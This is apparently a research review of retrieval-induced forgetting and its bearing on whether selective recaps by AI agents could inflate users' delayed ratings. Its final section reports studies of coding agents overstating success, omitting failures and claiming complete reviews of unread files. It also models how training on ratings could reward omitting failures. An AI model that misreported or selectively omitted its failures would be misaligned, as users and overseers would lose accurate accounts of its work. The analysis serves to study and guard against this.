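These losses are more than twice as large as those in most word-list experiments, and they did not depend reliably on whether the memories were positive, negative or neutral. When the topic was listeners' own negative memories, their recall was 15 to 35 points lower for related, unmentioned memories than for baseline memories. Each of those figures comes from only about a dozen people, so the variation between them means little.

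People in the conversations chose which memories to mention, so the ones they left out might have been weaker to begin with. Stone and colleagues checked whether the mentioned memories were the ones that had come to mind first in the original session, and found no sign that they were.

A more serious problem is that people in experiments of this type may forget which events they described in the first session without forgetting the events themselves, as Somos, Mazzoni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Be careful what you recall*. Someone who fails to list a car accident under "horrified" presumably still knows that it happened. Similarly, a user who cannot say which failures appeared in an earlier report may still remember that they all happened.

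These experiments also don't test the effect of a flattering recap. Each cue called up memories with a similar emotional tone, so recalling one tragedy impaired recall of other tragedies. A flattering recap reminds users of good outcomes and omits bad ones under the same heading. The pleasant memories might compete less with the unpleasant ones because they feel so different.

Other comparisons of negative and positive material have produced conflicting results. According to Stone and colleagues, Barnier, Hung and Conway found RIF in 2004 for positive, negative and neutral personal memories, and Wessel and Hauer found it in 2006 for negative ones. In studies that did not use personal memories, Dehli and Brennen found it only for neutral items, whereas Kuhbandner and colleagues found it for negative ones. In a 2021 experiment by Glazier and colleagues, which used material more like an agent's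 record, participants gave a speech and received a standard mixture of positive and negative feedback. Somos and colleagues report that RIF occurred for this feedback too. These results give no good reason to expect that a failure will be protected from RIF just because it was unpleasant.

### Events that researchers staged

Somos and colleagues arranged the events themselves to make sure they were testing memory for events. They invited students at the University of Hull to what they called a team-building study, and nobody mentioned a memory test. In groups of five to nine, the students played ten seated talking games in one room and then, in another room, ten games that involved moving around. Two days later, each student wrote down what they had done in five of the games from one room, three times per game. After 20 minutes of Sudoku, they tried to list all the games, with only the names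 of the rooms as cues.

The 32 students who completed the study recalled 4.53 of the five practiced games, 2.94 of the five unpracticed games from the same room, and 3.44 out of every five from the other room. The practice effect was about 22 percentage points and RIF was 10 points, close to the word-list result from 1994. Students tended to list the practiced games first, but those with a stronger tendency to do so did not forget more of the other games. The main limitation is that students only had to write the games' names, and someone can forget a game's name but remember playing it.

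In a 1999 study that Somos and colleagues describe, Koutstaal and colleagues had people perform 36 small actions, such as hammering a nail. Two days later, some of them recalled half of the actions with the help of photographs. Twenty minutes after that, they remembered fewer of the other actions than people who had reviewed nothing.

In both studies the review came two days after the events, so RIF can affect memories that are no longer fresh. However, the games and actions had no real consequences for the participants. No experiment described here has tested whether RIF affects memory of a mistake that cost someone money or ruined an evening.

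### Why strong memories can lose more

The inhibition account predicts more forgetting for strong competitors, which here would be the failures a user remembers best. *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in listeners as well as speakers. The strong items were words that come to mind quickly for their category, and the weak items were words that come to mind slowly. In each of two experiments, 28 pairs of students in Tianjin studied the words, then one student in each pair practiced half of the words in half of the categories aloud while the other rated the answers for accuracy. The students studied the list once in the first experiment and twice in the second. The listeners' results were as follows.

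| Words | Unrelated, unmentioned (Nrp) | Related, unmentioned (Rp−) | RIF in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, studied once | 47.6% | 35.1% | 12.5 |
| Weak, studied once | 29.8% | 27.4% | 2.4, not significant |
| Strong, studied twice | 62.4% | 50.5% | 11.9 |
| Weak, studied twice | 36.1% | 35.7% | 0.4, not significant |

Speakers showed a similar pattern, with RIF of 11 to 13 points for strong words and no significant forgetting of weak ones.

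Strong words lost more, but they were still easier to recall than weak ones. In the first experiment, listeners' recall was higher for strong words than for weak ones by 18 points in the unpracticed categories and 8 points in the practiced ones. If this applies to failed bookings, a recap would narrow the gap in recall between striking and trivial failures, but the user would probably still remember the striking ones better.

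The kind of strength also matters. Studying the words twice improved listeners' baseline recall of strong words by about 15 points but didn't increase RIF. Chu and colleagues suggest that a word may compete because it is typical of its category, not because someone has learned it well, though they add that one extra round of study might have been too little to make a difference. If typicality is what matters, a wrong hotel booking would be vulnerable to forgetting, however upset the user was, because hotels are among the first things people associate with travel bookings. An unusual failure, such as a ferry ticket issued in a pet's name, might be memorable without competing much.

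These results are inconclusive. Chu and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams and Zacks in which recall fell equally for strong and weak words, and blocking could explain that result. But no study described here found that strength alone protects a memory.

### From one minute to one week

The objection about time goes back to MacLeod and Macrae's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2001), which reported RIF when practice and the final test took place in the same session, but none when they were 24 hours apart. (The 6-point loss described earlier came from another condition, which delayed the practice instead of the test.) MacLeod and Macrae argued that suppression need only last until a person has finished the task at hand, since permanent suppression would amount to erasing the memory.

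Other researchers have also found no RIF after 24 hours, but some have found it after a week. Garcia-Bajos and colleagues (2009), for example, found it for details of an event that participants had witnessed. Participants could recall the details in any order, so they may have started with the practiced ones and then had trouble recalling the rest. An additional analysis provided some evidence against this explanation but did not rule it out.

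*On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2012) used a test that avoided the problem. Sixty-four students saw 48 words with their categories for one second each. In five rounds of practice, they tried to think of new members of half the categories from two-letter cues. They took a test on half of the original words after five minutes and on the other half after a week. Both tests gave the first letter of every word. Neither test included the new words from the practice, so nobody could recall them first. RIF was 15.3 points after five minutes and 8.9 points after a week. In a second experiment with three rounds of practice instead of five, RIF was 5.3 points after a week.

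*Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time* (Meixensperger and Bäuml, accepted by *Memory*) compared RIF after one minute, four hours, a day and a week. In the first experiment, 192 people practiced words from half of the categories they had studied, and each took one test at one of these intervals. In the second, 64 people practiced half the words in every category and another 64 practiced nothing. Everyone in the second experiment took a test at all four intervals, each on different categories. The table shows the size of RIF in standard deviations (*d*), with an asterisk for results that were not significant.

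| Experiment | Practice rounds | 1 to 5 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm and colleagues, first | 5 | 0.85 | – | – | 0.31 |
| Storm and colleagues, second | 3 | – | – | – | 0.23 |
| Meixensperger and Bäuml, first | 3 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.18* | 0.01* |
| Meixensperger and Bäuml, second | 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.22* | 0.07* |

Both teams found less RIF after a week than after a few minutes, although the drop that Storm and colleagues found, from 15.3 to 8.9 points, was not statistically reliable. The teams differ on whether any remained after a week, but the one-week effect after three rounds was so small that the Regensburg experiments could have missed it. Storm and colleagues also showed students each word for one second instead of five, and had them think up new words instead of recalling ones from the list. Either difference could have made the forgetting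 last longer.

### Why the gap closes

RIF is a difference between two recall rates, so it can disappear because people recover the suppressed items or because they forget the baseline items faster. Meixensperger and Bäuml described each rate with a standard forgetting curve:

recall after *t* hours = *a* × (1 + *t*)^−*b*

Here *a* is the level of recall right after practice and *b* is the rate of forgetting. People initially recalled fewer of the related unpracticed words than of the baseline words (a smaller *a*), but they then forgot the related words more slowly (a smaller *b*). As an invented example, suppose recall starts at 60% for baseline words, with *b* = 0.09, and at 48% for related words, with *b* = 0.05. The gap would shrink from 12 points to about 8 after four hours, 4 after a day and 1 after a week.

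In these experiments, the gap closed mainly because people forgot the baseline words faster. Storm and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a week, with their students' recall falling by 11.4 points for baseline words and 5.0 points for related ones. People may also recover particular items. In data from an earlier experiment, Storm and colleagues found that students missed 6.5% of the related words and 3.3% of the baseline words after five minutes but recalled them a week later. The related words had more room to improve, though, because students had missed more of them after five minutes.

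Even if RIF has worn off after a week, an agent's user might therefore still remember few of the failures, just as they would have without a recap.

In both experiments by Meixensperger and Bäuml, practiced words remained easier to recall than baseline words, and this advantage did not shrink reliably over the week. Even after any retrieval-induced forgetting had ended, a user who recalled the good bookings while reading a recap could therefore still remember the agent's record as better than it was.

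In Regensburg, the practiced words stayed strong but stopped impairing recall of the others, which suggests that strong memories of successes may not block memories of failures for as long as they stay strong. Meixensperger and Bäuml conclude that blocking can explain their results only if interference between items fades with time. However, their test reduced blocking by giving first letters and asking for the unpracticed words first. MacLeod and Macrae did not control the order of recall and still found no RIF after a day, but the result from Garcia-Bajos and colleagues leaves open whether blocking sometimes lasts longer.

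### Repeated recaps

More rounds of practice can produce more forgetting. Storm and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which RIF was 1 point after one round, 5 after two and 9 after three. Together with the 15.3 points after five rounds, this suggests a steady increase. A larger effect should also take longer to fade, which fits the one-week figures of 5.3 points after three rounds and 8.9 after five. But those two figures come from separate experiments, and at the time no single experiment had varied the number of rounds and tested memory days later. Other research, including the photo reviews in Essex, has found little or no increase from extra practice.

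An agent's recaps would also be further apart than the laboratory rounds, which followed one another within minutes. An agent might report weekly. Coman and colleagues suggest that RIF could last longer if people spread their practice out, but they did not test this. Storm and colleagues think that long-lasting forgetting may occur mainly when people repeatedly suppress the same memories and never come across them in between. This could happen to a user who reads a flattering recap every week and hears nothing more about a failed booking, if each recap leads them to recall the earlier successes and not just read the new ones.

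Frequent recaps also shorten the time between the latest recap and the rating, which is the interval that matters for RIF. If an app sends a summary of the past three months and asks for a rating an hour later, the user rates the agent soon enough for RIF to be detectable, even though the bookings are months old. But reminders that come long after an event sometimes improve memory of what they omit, so the summary could weaken or strengthen the user's memory of the failures it leaves out.

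An early rating could also prolong the bias. People who take a memory test soon after practice recall more baseline items than suppressed ones, which gives the baseline items extra practice for any later test. Storm and colleagues prevented this by testing each word only once, so they think everyday forgetting could last longer than the forgetting they measured. A user who reviews the agent right after a recap might mention the bookings that come to mind, then remember those bookings a month later.

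### The failures most at risk

None of these experiments involved an agent's failures, so applying the results to agents requires extrapolation. What happens to the user after a failure may best predict whether they forget it. In the experiment by Storm and colleagues, seeing the unpracticed words again between rounds of practice prevented RIF, even on the test a week later. Costly failures usually bring their own reminders, such as the charge for a replacement ticket on a bank statement. These reminders would probably protect the memory more than the emotional force of the event would.

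The same reasoning applies to unresolved failures. A pending refund keeps reminding the user of the failed booking, and they may check on it every few days. Once the refund arrives, these reminders stop, and later recaps could have more effect. An agent that quickly repairs its mistakes would then benefit from both the repair and the user's fading memory of the mistake.

Users are more likely to forget minor failures than serious ones, but a recap of successes wouldn't always make much difference. If an agent misspelled the user's middle name on a museum ticket, the user would probably forget it anyway, and the error would hardly compete with memories of good bookings. A recap is probably most likely to make users forget a failure that they noticed, that comes readily to mind alongside the successes, and that had no further consequences, such as a hotel room that faced the street when the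 user had asked for a quiet one.

For such a failure, there is good evidence of RIF within minutes of a recap that makes the user recall the successes, and reasonable evidence of it up to about four hours later. After a day, the effect is small or absent. One team found RIF a week after intensive practice, but another did not find it a week after less practice. None of these experiments on RIF tested memory after more than a week, so there is no direct evidence about a rating given a month after the last recap.

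## Whether forgetting failures raises a delayed rating

A user can forget that an agent made them miss a flight and still dislike the agent. People often form an opinion as events happen, and the opinion can outlast their memory of the events. If a user bases the rating on that opinion, a recap could make every failure harder to recall without changing the rating. Retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF) should affect the rating only if the user bases it on the bookings they remember.

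### Opinions formed at the time and opinions worked out later

Hastie and Park (1986), in *The relationship between memory and judgment depends on whether the judgment task...*, distinguished on-line judgments from memory-based ones. In an on-line judgment (meaning "as it happens"), a person updates an opinion with each new piece of information, and later needs to remember only the opinion. In a memory-based judgment, the person has no opinion ready when asked for one, so they recall what facts they can and form an opinion from those.

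Fernandes (2011), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting and judgements in impression formation*, describes the four experiments in which Hastie and Park tested the idea. Some participants knew before they read about a person that they would have to judge, for example, the person's friendliness or suitability for a job. Others found out only after reading. Judgments correlated substantially with recall in the second group but not in the first. Hastie and Park thought that people make most social judgments on-line.

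A user stranded at an airport probably forms an opinion of the agent right away, if only because they have to decide whether to let it make the next booking. Users are more likely to judge from memory when they paid little attention to the work, such as invoices paid in the background, and did not expect anyone to ask about it.

The number of agents might also matter. In a 1994 study that Fernandes describes, McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton asked people to memorize statements about either one individual or a group, and they formed on-line impressions of the individual but not of the group. A user with one named assistant may therefore have an opinion of it from the start, while a user whose bookings pass between several agents may have no overall opinion until the rating form arrives.

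Fernandes reports that Tormala and Petty found that people with a strong tendency to evaluate things form attitudes on-line, while others rely more on memory. Bizer and colleagues found that people were more certain of attitudes they had formed on-line, and that those attitudes better predicted their intentions. A recap may therefore have the most influence on ratings from users who don't feel strongly about the agent.

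A recap's wording could also influence a judgment made from memory. In experiments by Lerouge and Smeesters, which Fernandes also describes, people learned about someone and then had a trait brought to mind. When they later judged the person from memory, their judgments shifted toward the trait, apparently because it made matching information easier to recall. A recap that calls the agent "reliable" might have a similar effect even if it lists no bookings.

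Some researchers think that studies like Hastie and Park's underestimate the role of memory. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that asking people to recall the original facts poorly measures what they had in mind when they made a judgment. When he compared measures directly, he found a link between memory and judgment using one that participants generated themselves, but not using a standard recall measure. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* likewise argues that detecting the link requires more comprehensive measures. Experiments avoid much of this problem if they change what people can recall and then test whether their judgments also change.

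### Forgetting someone's faults without liking them more

*Social metacognitive judgments* (Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2005) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first, 96 students in Los Angeles learned about four people, each with a photograph, a name and ten traits. Five of the traits were neutral, such as "quiet" or "cautious". The other five were positive for two of the people and negative, such as "rude" or "greedy", for the other two. Students then practiced recalling the neutral traits of one likeable and one unlikeable person. For the other two people, they practiced unrelated words.

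Students rated each person's likeability by marking a line 15.4 cm long, once before the practice and once after it, and then tried to recall the traits. They remembered 40% of the negative traits if they had practiced the same person's neutral traits, and 51% if they had not. However, the average likeability rating of the unlikeable people rose from 4.8 cm to 5.1 cm whether or not students had practiced their neutral traits. For the likeable people, practice also clearly reduced recall of positive traits but had no reliable effect on ratings.

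The practice also made the neutral traits much easier to recall. At the reported recall rates, negative traits made up about 54% of what students remembered about an unlikeable person without practice, and about 36% with it. If students had based their ratings on this mix of traits, practice should have moved the ratings toward neutral. Within each group of people, the number of positive or negative traits a student recalled about a person was also unrelated to how much the student liked that person (correlations of −0.03 and 0.02).

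A second experiment, with 64 students, had the same outcome when each person was given a mixture of positive, negative and neutral traits. Students in both experiments might have repeated their first rating, so in the third, 40 students gave only one rating, after the practice. They also learned about behavior, such as "tells lies to impress people", instead of traits. Recall of the negative behavior fell from 59% to 46%, but the average rating was 5.6 cm with practice and 5.5 cm without.

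Hastie and Park's distinction would predict this, because Storm and colleagues had told students to form impressions of the four people and said they might later play a game with one of them. The students therefore had a reason to judge each person on-line. Storm and colleagues also cite a 21-year-old student who, after a severe head injury, could not remember her first year of college but could still describe her personality accurately. They conclude that impressions tend to persist unless people learn something new, but leave open whether repeated selective recall over a longer period could change them.

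Fernandes found much the same with ratings of honesty, which did not change significantly even when participants forgot traits. In the last set of experiments, participants also did a behavioral task, which showed an effect of forgetting when it came before the recall test and a rebound when it came afterwards. Forgetting may therefore influence how people act toward someone even when it doesn't change the rating they give.

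If these findings apply to agents, a user who made up their mind at the airport will not rate the agent higher just because the airport has become harder to remember. But the recap could still change their opinion by giving them new information, for example that the hotel the agent found was cheaper than they realized.

### Choosing between two job candidates

Forgetting has affected decisions when people had no reason to form an opinion in advance. *Memory dynamics and decision making in younger and older adults* (Lechuga, Gómez-Ariza and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study by Iglesias-Parro and Gómez-Ariza in which people learned six facts about each of two men, Antonio and Braulio. Three of the facts about each man were traits that would help him sell insurance by phone, such as being persuasive or having a nice voice. The other three were irrelevant, such as being left-handed. Participants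 then practiced recalling the irrelevant facts about one man. They learned only afterward that they had to choose one of the two for a sales job.

People who could see all the facts when they judged the candidates split evenly between them. After the practice, participants had more trouble recalling the practiced man's useful qualities and tended to choose the other man. The recap would bias judgments the opposite way, by making people forget the agent's faults instead of its merits. A follow-up, *Inhibition as an adaptive mechanism in memory-based choices* (2009), covered both positive and negative information and found neither forgetting nor biased choices when the practice involved no competition between memories.

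Lechuga and colleagues repeated the experiment with 39 young adults and 42 people aged 60 to 75. Half of each age group practiced recalling the irrelevant facts, and the rest read the same facts aloud.

| Age group and practice | RIF for useful qualities, in points | Chose the unpracticed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, recalling | 22 | 84% |
| Young, reading aloud | −5 | 55% |
| Older, recalling | 12 | 50% |
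| Older, reading aloud | 0 | 55% |

The older participants also forgot useful qualities after recalling the irrelevant ones, but their choices were unaffected. Lechuga and colleagues suggest that older people are more inclined to form an impression of someone while learning about them, and that these participants therefore did not need to recall the details later. The study did not measure how participants made their decisions, so this explanation is a guess. The result does show that people can forget relevant facts without making a biased choice.

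Reading aloud is closer than recall to what a user does with a recap, and it biased neither age group, but the groups were small. Among young adults, 16 of 19 chose the unpracticed candidate after recalling facts, compared with 11 of 20 after reading them, and the difference is not significant in an exact test (*p* ≈ 0.08). Reading did improve recall of the practiced facts, by 19 points among young adults. That gain was unlikely to affect the decision, because facts such as being left-handed have no bearing on selling insurance. The successes in a recap do bear on the rating, so the null result for reading does not show that rereading them would be harmless.

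### Choosing a treatment for a friend

*Memory Accessibility and Medical Decision-Making for Significant Others* (Coman, Coman and Hirst, 2013) contains the experiment most relevant to recaps, because its participants read a selective document and then made a decision. They learned about Wheeler's syndrome, a disease the researchers invented so that no participant would already know about it, and about three advantages and three disadvantages of each of four treatments. In a first experiment, 24 students knew from the start that the patient was their imaginary best friend, Laura, and read her medical profile. A statement such as "The treatment can be taken by people with stomach problems" counted as an advantage because Laura had stomach problems.

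After a five-minute break, students had seven minutes with a brochure that described two of the four treatments and gave either only their advantages or only their disadvantages. They had to mark each statement as an advantage or a disadvantage. After another break, they tried to recall everything they had learned about all four. For the two treatments in the brochure, they recalled fewer of the facts it had left out than they did of the matching facts about the other two treatments. Coman and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 0.05 level, but their test statistic, *F*(1, 18) = 4.23, corresponds to a two-sided *p* of about 0.054. The researchers found no reliable practice effect.

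The second experiment, with 48 students, added the decision. To separate RIF from the practice effect, Coman and colleagues filled the brochure with facts that had no bearing on Laura's case. One fact was that people with an aspirin allergy could take a certain treatment, but Laura had no such allergy. The facts the brochure left out did matter to her. Students saw Laura's profile only at the end of the experiment, when they had to choose her treatment, so they could not have worked out the best option earlier. Half took a memory test before choosing. The rest did an unrelated task for the same length of time, in case the test itself affected their choice.

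If the brochure listed irrelevant advantages of two treatments, readers were expected to forget those treatments' relevant disadvantages and so prefer them. If it listed irrelevant disadvantages, readers were expected to forget the relevant advantages and prefer the treatments it didn't mention. Of the 48 students, 33 (69%) chose as predicted; about 24 would have done so by guessing. The proportion was similar with and without the memory test. The test also showed RIF more clearly than in the first experiment (*p* < 0.01).

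Coman and colleagues also found that students who forgot more were more likely to choose as predicted, with an odds ratio of 85.65. The ratio is this large because it compares no forgetting with forgetting of 100 percentage points. For a more realistic difference of 10 points, the odds of the predicted choice rise by a factor of about 1.6. This estimate uses only the 24 students who took the memory test, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.0 (almost no effect) to 2.4.

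The design does not rule out another explanation. Someone who has just read three advantages of a treatment may be left with a vague feeling that it is good, even if none of the advantages applies to Laura. Reading three disadvantages could put them off in the same way. Either feeling would lead to the choice that RIF predicts. The size of a student's practice effect did not predict their choice, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but with 24 students the analysis could easily have missed a link.

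The study also differs from an agent's recap in several ways. Marking each statement as an advantage or a disadvantage probably made students think about it more than a user would, and could have encouraged covert retrieval. Students made their choice in the same session, and Coman and colleagues say they cannot be certain the effect would survive a long delay. They add that people who have enough time while reading to think about everything they know might remember the omitted facts better. The students were also choosing among four options, where a small difference in memory can determine the choice. A user who rates a single agent isn't comparing it with another whose failures are easier to recall, so the same difference might shift the rating only slightly.

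### Which of these situations a user is in

The results conflict less than they seem to. Storm and colleagues told people from the start to form impressions, and forgetting did not change their ratings. In the hiring and treatment experiments, people learned what they had to decide only after the selective practice, and forgetting seems to have influenced the choices of at least the younger participants. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether people gave ratings or made choices, so the timing of the instructions may not fully explain the different results.

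A user normally knows from the start what they want from a booking, which makes them more like the participants in the impression experiments. But a rating form can include questions they have not considered. They may have a firm opinion of the agent's competence but none on whether they would recommend it for business travel or trust it with an elderly parent's trip. To answer, they would have to think back over particular bookings, much as the students did when they finally saw Laura's profile.

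None of these experiments asked people to rate a product, service or worker they had dealt with themselves, and none measured judgments days after the selective practice.

### How far a rating could move

A simple calculation shows how large the bias could be for a user who does rate from memory. Take the ten travel bookings again, six successful and four failed, and suppose that the rating equals the share of successes among the bookings the user recalls:

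rating = successes recalled ÷ all bookings recalled

The recall rates below are invented for illustration. The last column uses the same rates but counts each failure twice, since people often give bad experiences more weight.

| What the recap does | Successes recalled | Failures recalled | Rating | Rating if failures count twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no recap) | 50% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
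| Strengthens successes | 75% | 50% | 69% | 53% |
| Strengthens successes and causes RIF | 75% | 40% | 74% | 58% |
| Strengthens successes and brings back failures | 75% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

With no recap, the user recalls three successes and two failures, and the rating matches the agent's true record of 60%. The practice effect alone raises the rating by 9 points, even though the user remembers the failures as well as before. Retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF) adds about 5 more. If the recap instead helps the user recall the failures, as some experiments on late reminders suggest, the rating is still 5 points too high because the recap improves recall of the successes more. Giving failures twice the weight lowers every rating but makes the total effect of the recap slightly larger.

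The second row is probably a better guide than the third for a user who only rereads the successes. It is probably also better for a rating given a week after the recap, because the practice effect outlasted RIF in the Regensburg experiments.

Many users will probably combine what they remember with an opinion they formed earlier. If that opinion matches the true record and a user weights it equally with the bookings they recall, the 74% in the third row becomes 67%. If the user relies only on the earlier opinion, the rating stays at 60% in every row.

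Users who notice that the recap lists only successes might also correct for the bias themselves. Coman and colleagues point out that people may know that repetition aids memory, but are less likely to realize they have forgotten related facts. If so, RIF could affect ratings more than its size suggests, because users would correct only for the practice effect.

The calculation leaves out how easily each booking comes to mind. When people struggle to think of examples, they sometimes conclude that there are few. A form that asks for five things that went wrong could therefore raise the rating from a user who struggles to name more than two. Asking for only one would avoid giving that impression.

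## Whether agents leave failures out, and whether delayed ratings would reward it

Flattering recaps can bias ratings only if agents write them. No published study appears to have examined agents' summaries of past jobs, like the one in the travel example, but several have compared what coding agents tell their users with records of what the agents did. The agents' reports leave out a great deal and often overstate success. It is less clear whether they leave out failures more than successes, and nobody seems to have tested whether training on delayed ratings would make agents do so.

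### How much of the work reaches the report

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 37 programming tasks based on real software bugs. The agents investigated each bug, fixed it, ran tests and assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user after each stage. A language model answered 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed. It scored 52.0% when it read only the reports and 92.7% when it read the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing information.

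The gap remained when the work succeeded. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agents had fixed the bug, readers of the reports scored 57.1% at the final stage and readers of the full record scored 91.9%, a gap of 34.8 points.

These readers were language models, and the questions were often about details a person might not need, such as the name of a test script. Two human annotators checked 195 of the facts readers had failed to recover. One attributed 55% of the lost information to events the report mentioned without enough detail and 42% to events it did not mention. The other attributed 59% and 34%. Vague reporting may therefore account for more than half of the gap.

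In everyday use, agents mention even less of what they do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are probably harmless, because sessions averaged 65 recorded actions and few users want to hear about every file the agent opened.

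The proportion was similar whether or not the session later needed human correction, so agents did not report less fully on sessions that went badly. But this compares whole sessions, and an agent could still favor its successes within each one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work, though they compared only broad types of action, such as reading or editing files. If a travel agent's recaps did the same, they might describe the trip it meant to arrange instead of the one it actually arranged.

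### Claims that the work succeeded

Agents also make false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem, 235 of 339 claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. That percentage may not hold for all false claims, since users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong number in a summary.

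In one of these cases, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfulfilled. Most of what the agent reported was true, which would have made the failure easy to miss.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16,118 occasions in 20,574 sessions when developers objected to something an agent had done. Of these, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of problems fell. The count excludes misreports that developers didn't notice, or noticed but didn't object to.

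These studies are not fully independent. Yang and colleagues used the same collection of sessions, SWE-chat, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study also came from it. Yang and colleagues also started from Tang and colleagues' list of misreports to find their admitted cases.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence. It classifies problems that users described online, including 679 cases (10.3%) in which agents misreported their own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. That resembles a recap of a mostly successful job that leaves out the one failure.

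Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine recent models on programming projects of 5 to 15 steps in *Multi-step SWE* and classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In 26%, it named specific failed checks or missing features, and in 19% it wrote no final report. Agents also reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed, so such a report is only weak evidence of success.

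The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A result for one agent may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Some of these agents probably hadn't detected their failures. They often stopped once their own tests passed, but hidden tests then found errors. An agent that mistakenly believes it booked the right hotel will report a success without choosing to leave anything out. In other cases, the agent had seen evidence of the error and explained it away.

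*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review, and they left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Ignorance is a less likely explanation here, because the agents had records of which files they had opened. The study counts undisclosed gaps as well as false claims, so it comes closer than the others to measuring the omissions that matter in a recap.

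### Whether reports leave out failures more than successes

A report can omit most of the work without favoring successes. If a recap named three of the six good bookings and two of the four bad ones, it would leave out half the record, but failures would still make up 40% of what it listed. To show that agents favor their successes, a study must compare how often they omit each kind of outcome.

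Xu and colleagues come closest. They sorted their questions by subject and compared the agents' answers with those of readers who had only the reports. The table shows how many points higher the agents scored than the readers, first with the original reports and then with an ordinary summary of the work added.

| Subject of the question | Questions | Gap with original reports | Gap with a summary added |
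|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 437 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Rejected options | 120 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| Progress | 987 | 39.0 | 36.9 |
| Facts | 1,866 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| Risks | 415 | 28.5 | 27.5 |

The gap for failures was more than twice the gap for progress, and an ordinary summary barely reduced it. An automatic classification attributed 89% of the missing information about failures to reports that did not convey it, compared with 55% for progress.

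However, the "failures" include setbacks that the agent later overcame. In one task, an agent temporarily undid its changes to run a comparison, and the command crashed before any tests ran. The agent restored its changes, ran the comparison again and reported only the final results. For a travel agent, the equivalent would be a hotel website that crashed before the booking went through. Few users would want to read about that, and leaving it out would not make the agent's record look better than it was. Also, "progress" is not the same as success, and the researchers did not match the questions about failures and progress for difficulty.

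Risks had the smallest gap in the table, possibly because the agents had instructions to assess remaining risks at the end. If so, asking agents for bad news may be enough to make them report more of it. The study did not test this by running the same tasks without those instructions.

The result gives some reason to expect that agents omit failures more than successes, but it doesn't establish that they omit failed outcomes, such as a wrong hotel booking. It also comes from programming, where users can often test the work right away, whereas a traveler may not discover a problem for weeks. None of these studies measured what users later remembered. The agents were also reporting on work they had just done, not choosing which of several past jobs to mention again.

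### How ratings could train agents to omit failures

Even if agents don't favor their successes in recaps now, training could teach them to. Many developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn higher scores more likely. Suppose an AI travel agent sends each user a monthly recap, the user rates the agent a few days later, and the developer uses the rating as the score. If recaps without failures earn higher ratings on average, training will make such recaps more common.

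This can happen without any intention to deceive and without any knowledge of how memory works. Let *q* be the probability that the agent leaves out the failures, *A* the average rating when it does, and *B* the average rating when it doesn't. In a simple model with only these two options, a standard training method pushes the agent toward omission with a strength proportional to:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*A* − *B*)

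The push depends on the difference in ratings, whatever causes that difference. It also requires some variation in whether the agent omits failures, because an agent that always lists them (*q* = 0) is never rewarded for leaving them out. With a 9-point difference in ratings, the push is 25 times as strong when the agent omits failures half the time as when it omits them 1% of the time. Coding agents already leave out much of their work, so a real agent would probably start with enough variation for a strong push.

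The argument needs several conditions to hold, and a developer or user could break any of them.

| Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The recap comes before the rating | The developer collects the rating first |
| The agent decides what to include | Software fills in a fixed list of every job |
| Omitting failures raises the average rating | Users notice the omission, or rate from an opinion they already hold |
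| The developer trains on the rating | The developer uses other measures, such as whether a booking was correct |
| Training gives the recap credit for the rating | The training process rewards only the bookings, or the effect is too small to detect |

The third condition is the least certain. In the earlier calculation for a user who rates from memory, the recap raised the rating by 9 points through the practice effect alone, and by 14 with retrieval-induced forgetting (RIF) added. But a user who notices that the recap left out a missed flight may trust the agent less. If an unnoticed omission raises the rating by *g* points and a noticed one lowers it by *l*, omission pays only when:

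chance of being noticed < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Suppose an agent loses 30 rating points when a user notices an omission. If an unnoticed omission gains it 9 points, leaving failures out raises its average rating as long as users notice less than 23% of the time. If the gain is 14 points, that threshold rises to 32%. In this example, RIF would make omission worthwhile in somewhat more situations, but most of the incentive would exist without it.

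Users seem to dislike discovering a misreport. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of users' messages in cases where the users had challenged a claim, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with the problem. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably about the faulty software rather than the report, so the figures do not show how much the misreport itself would lower a rating.

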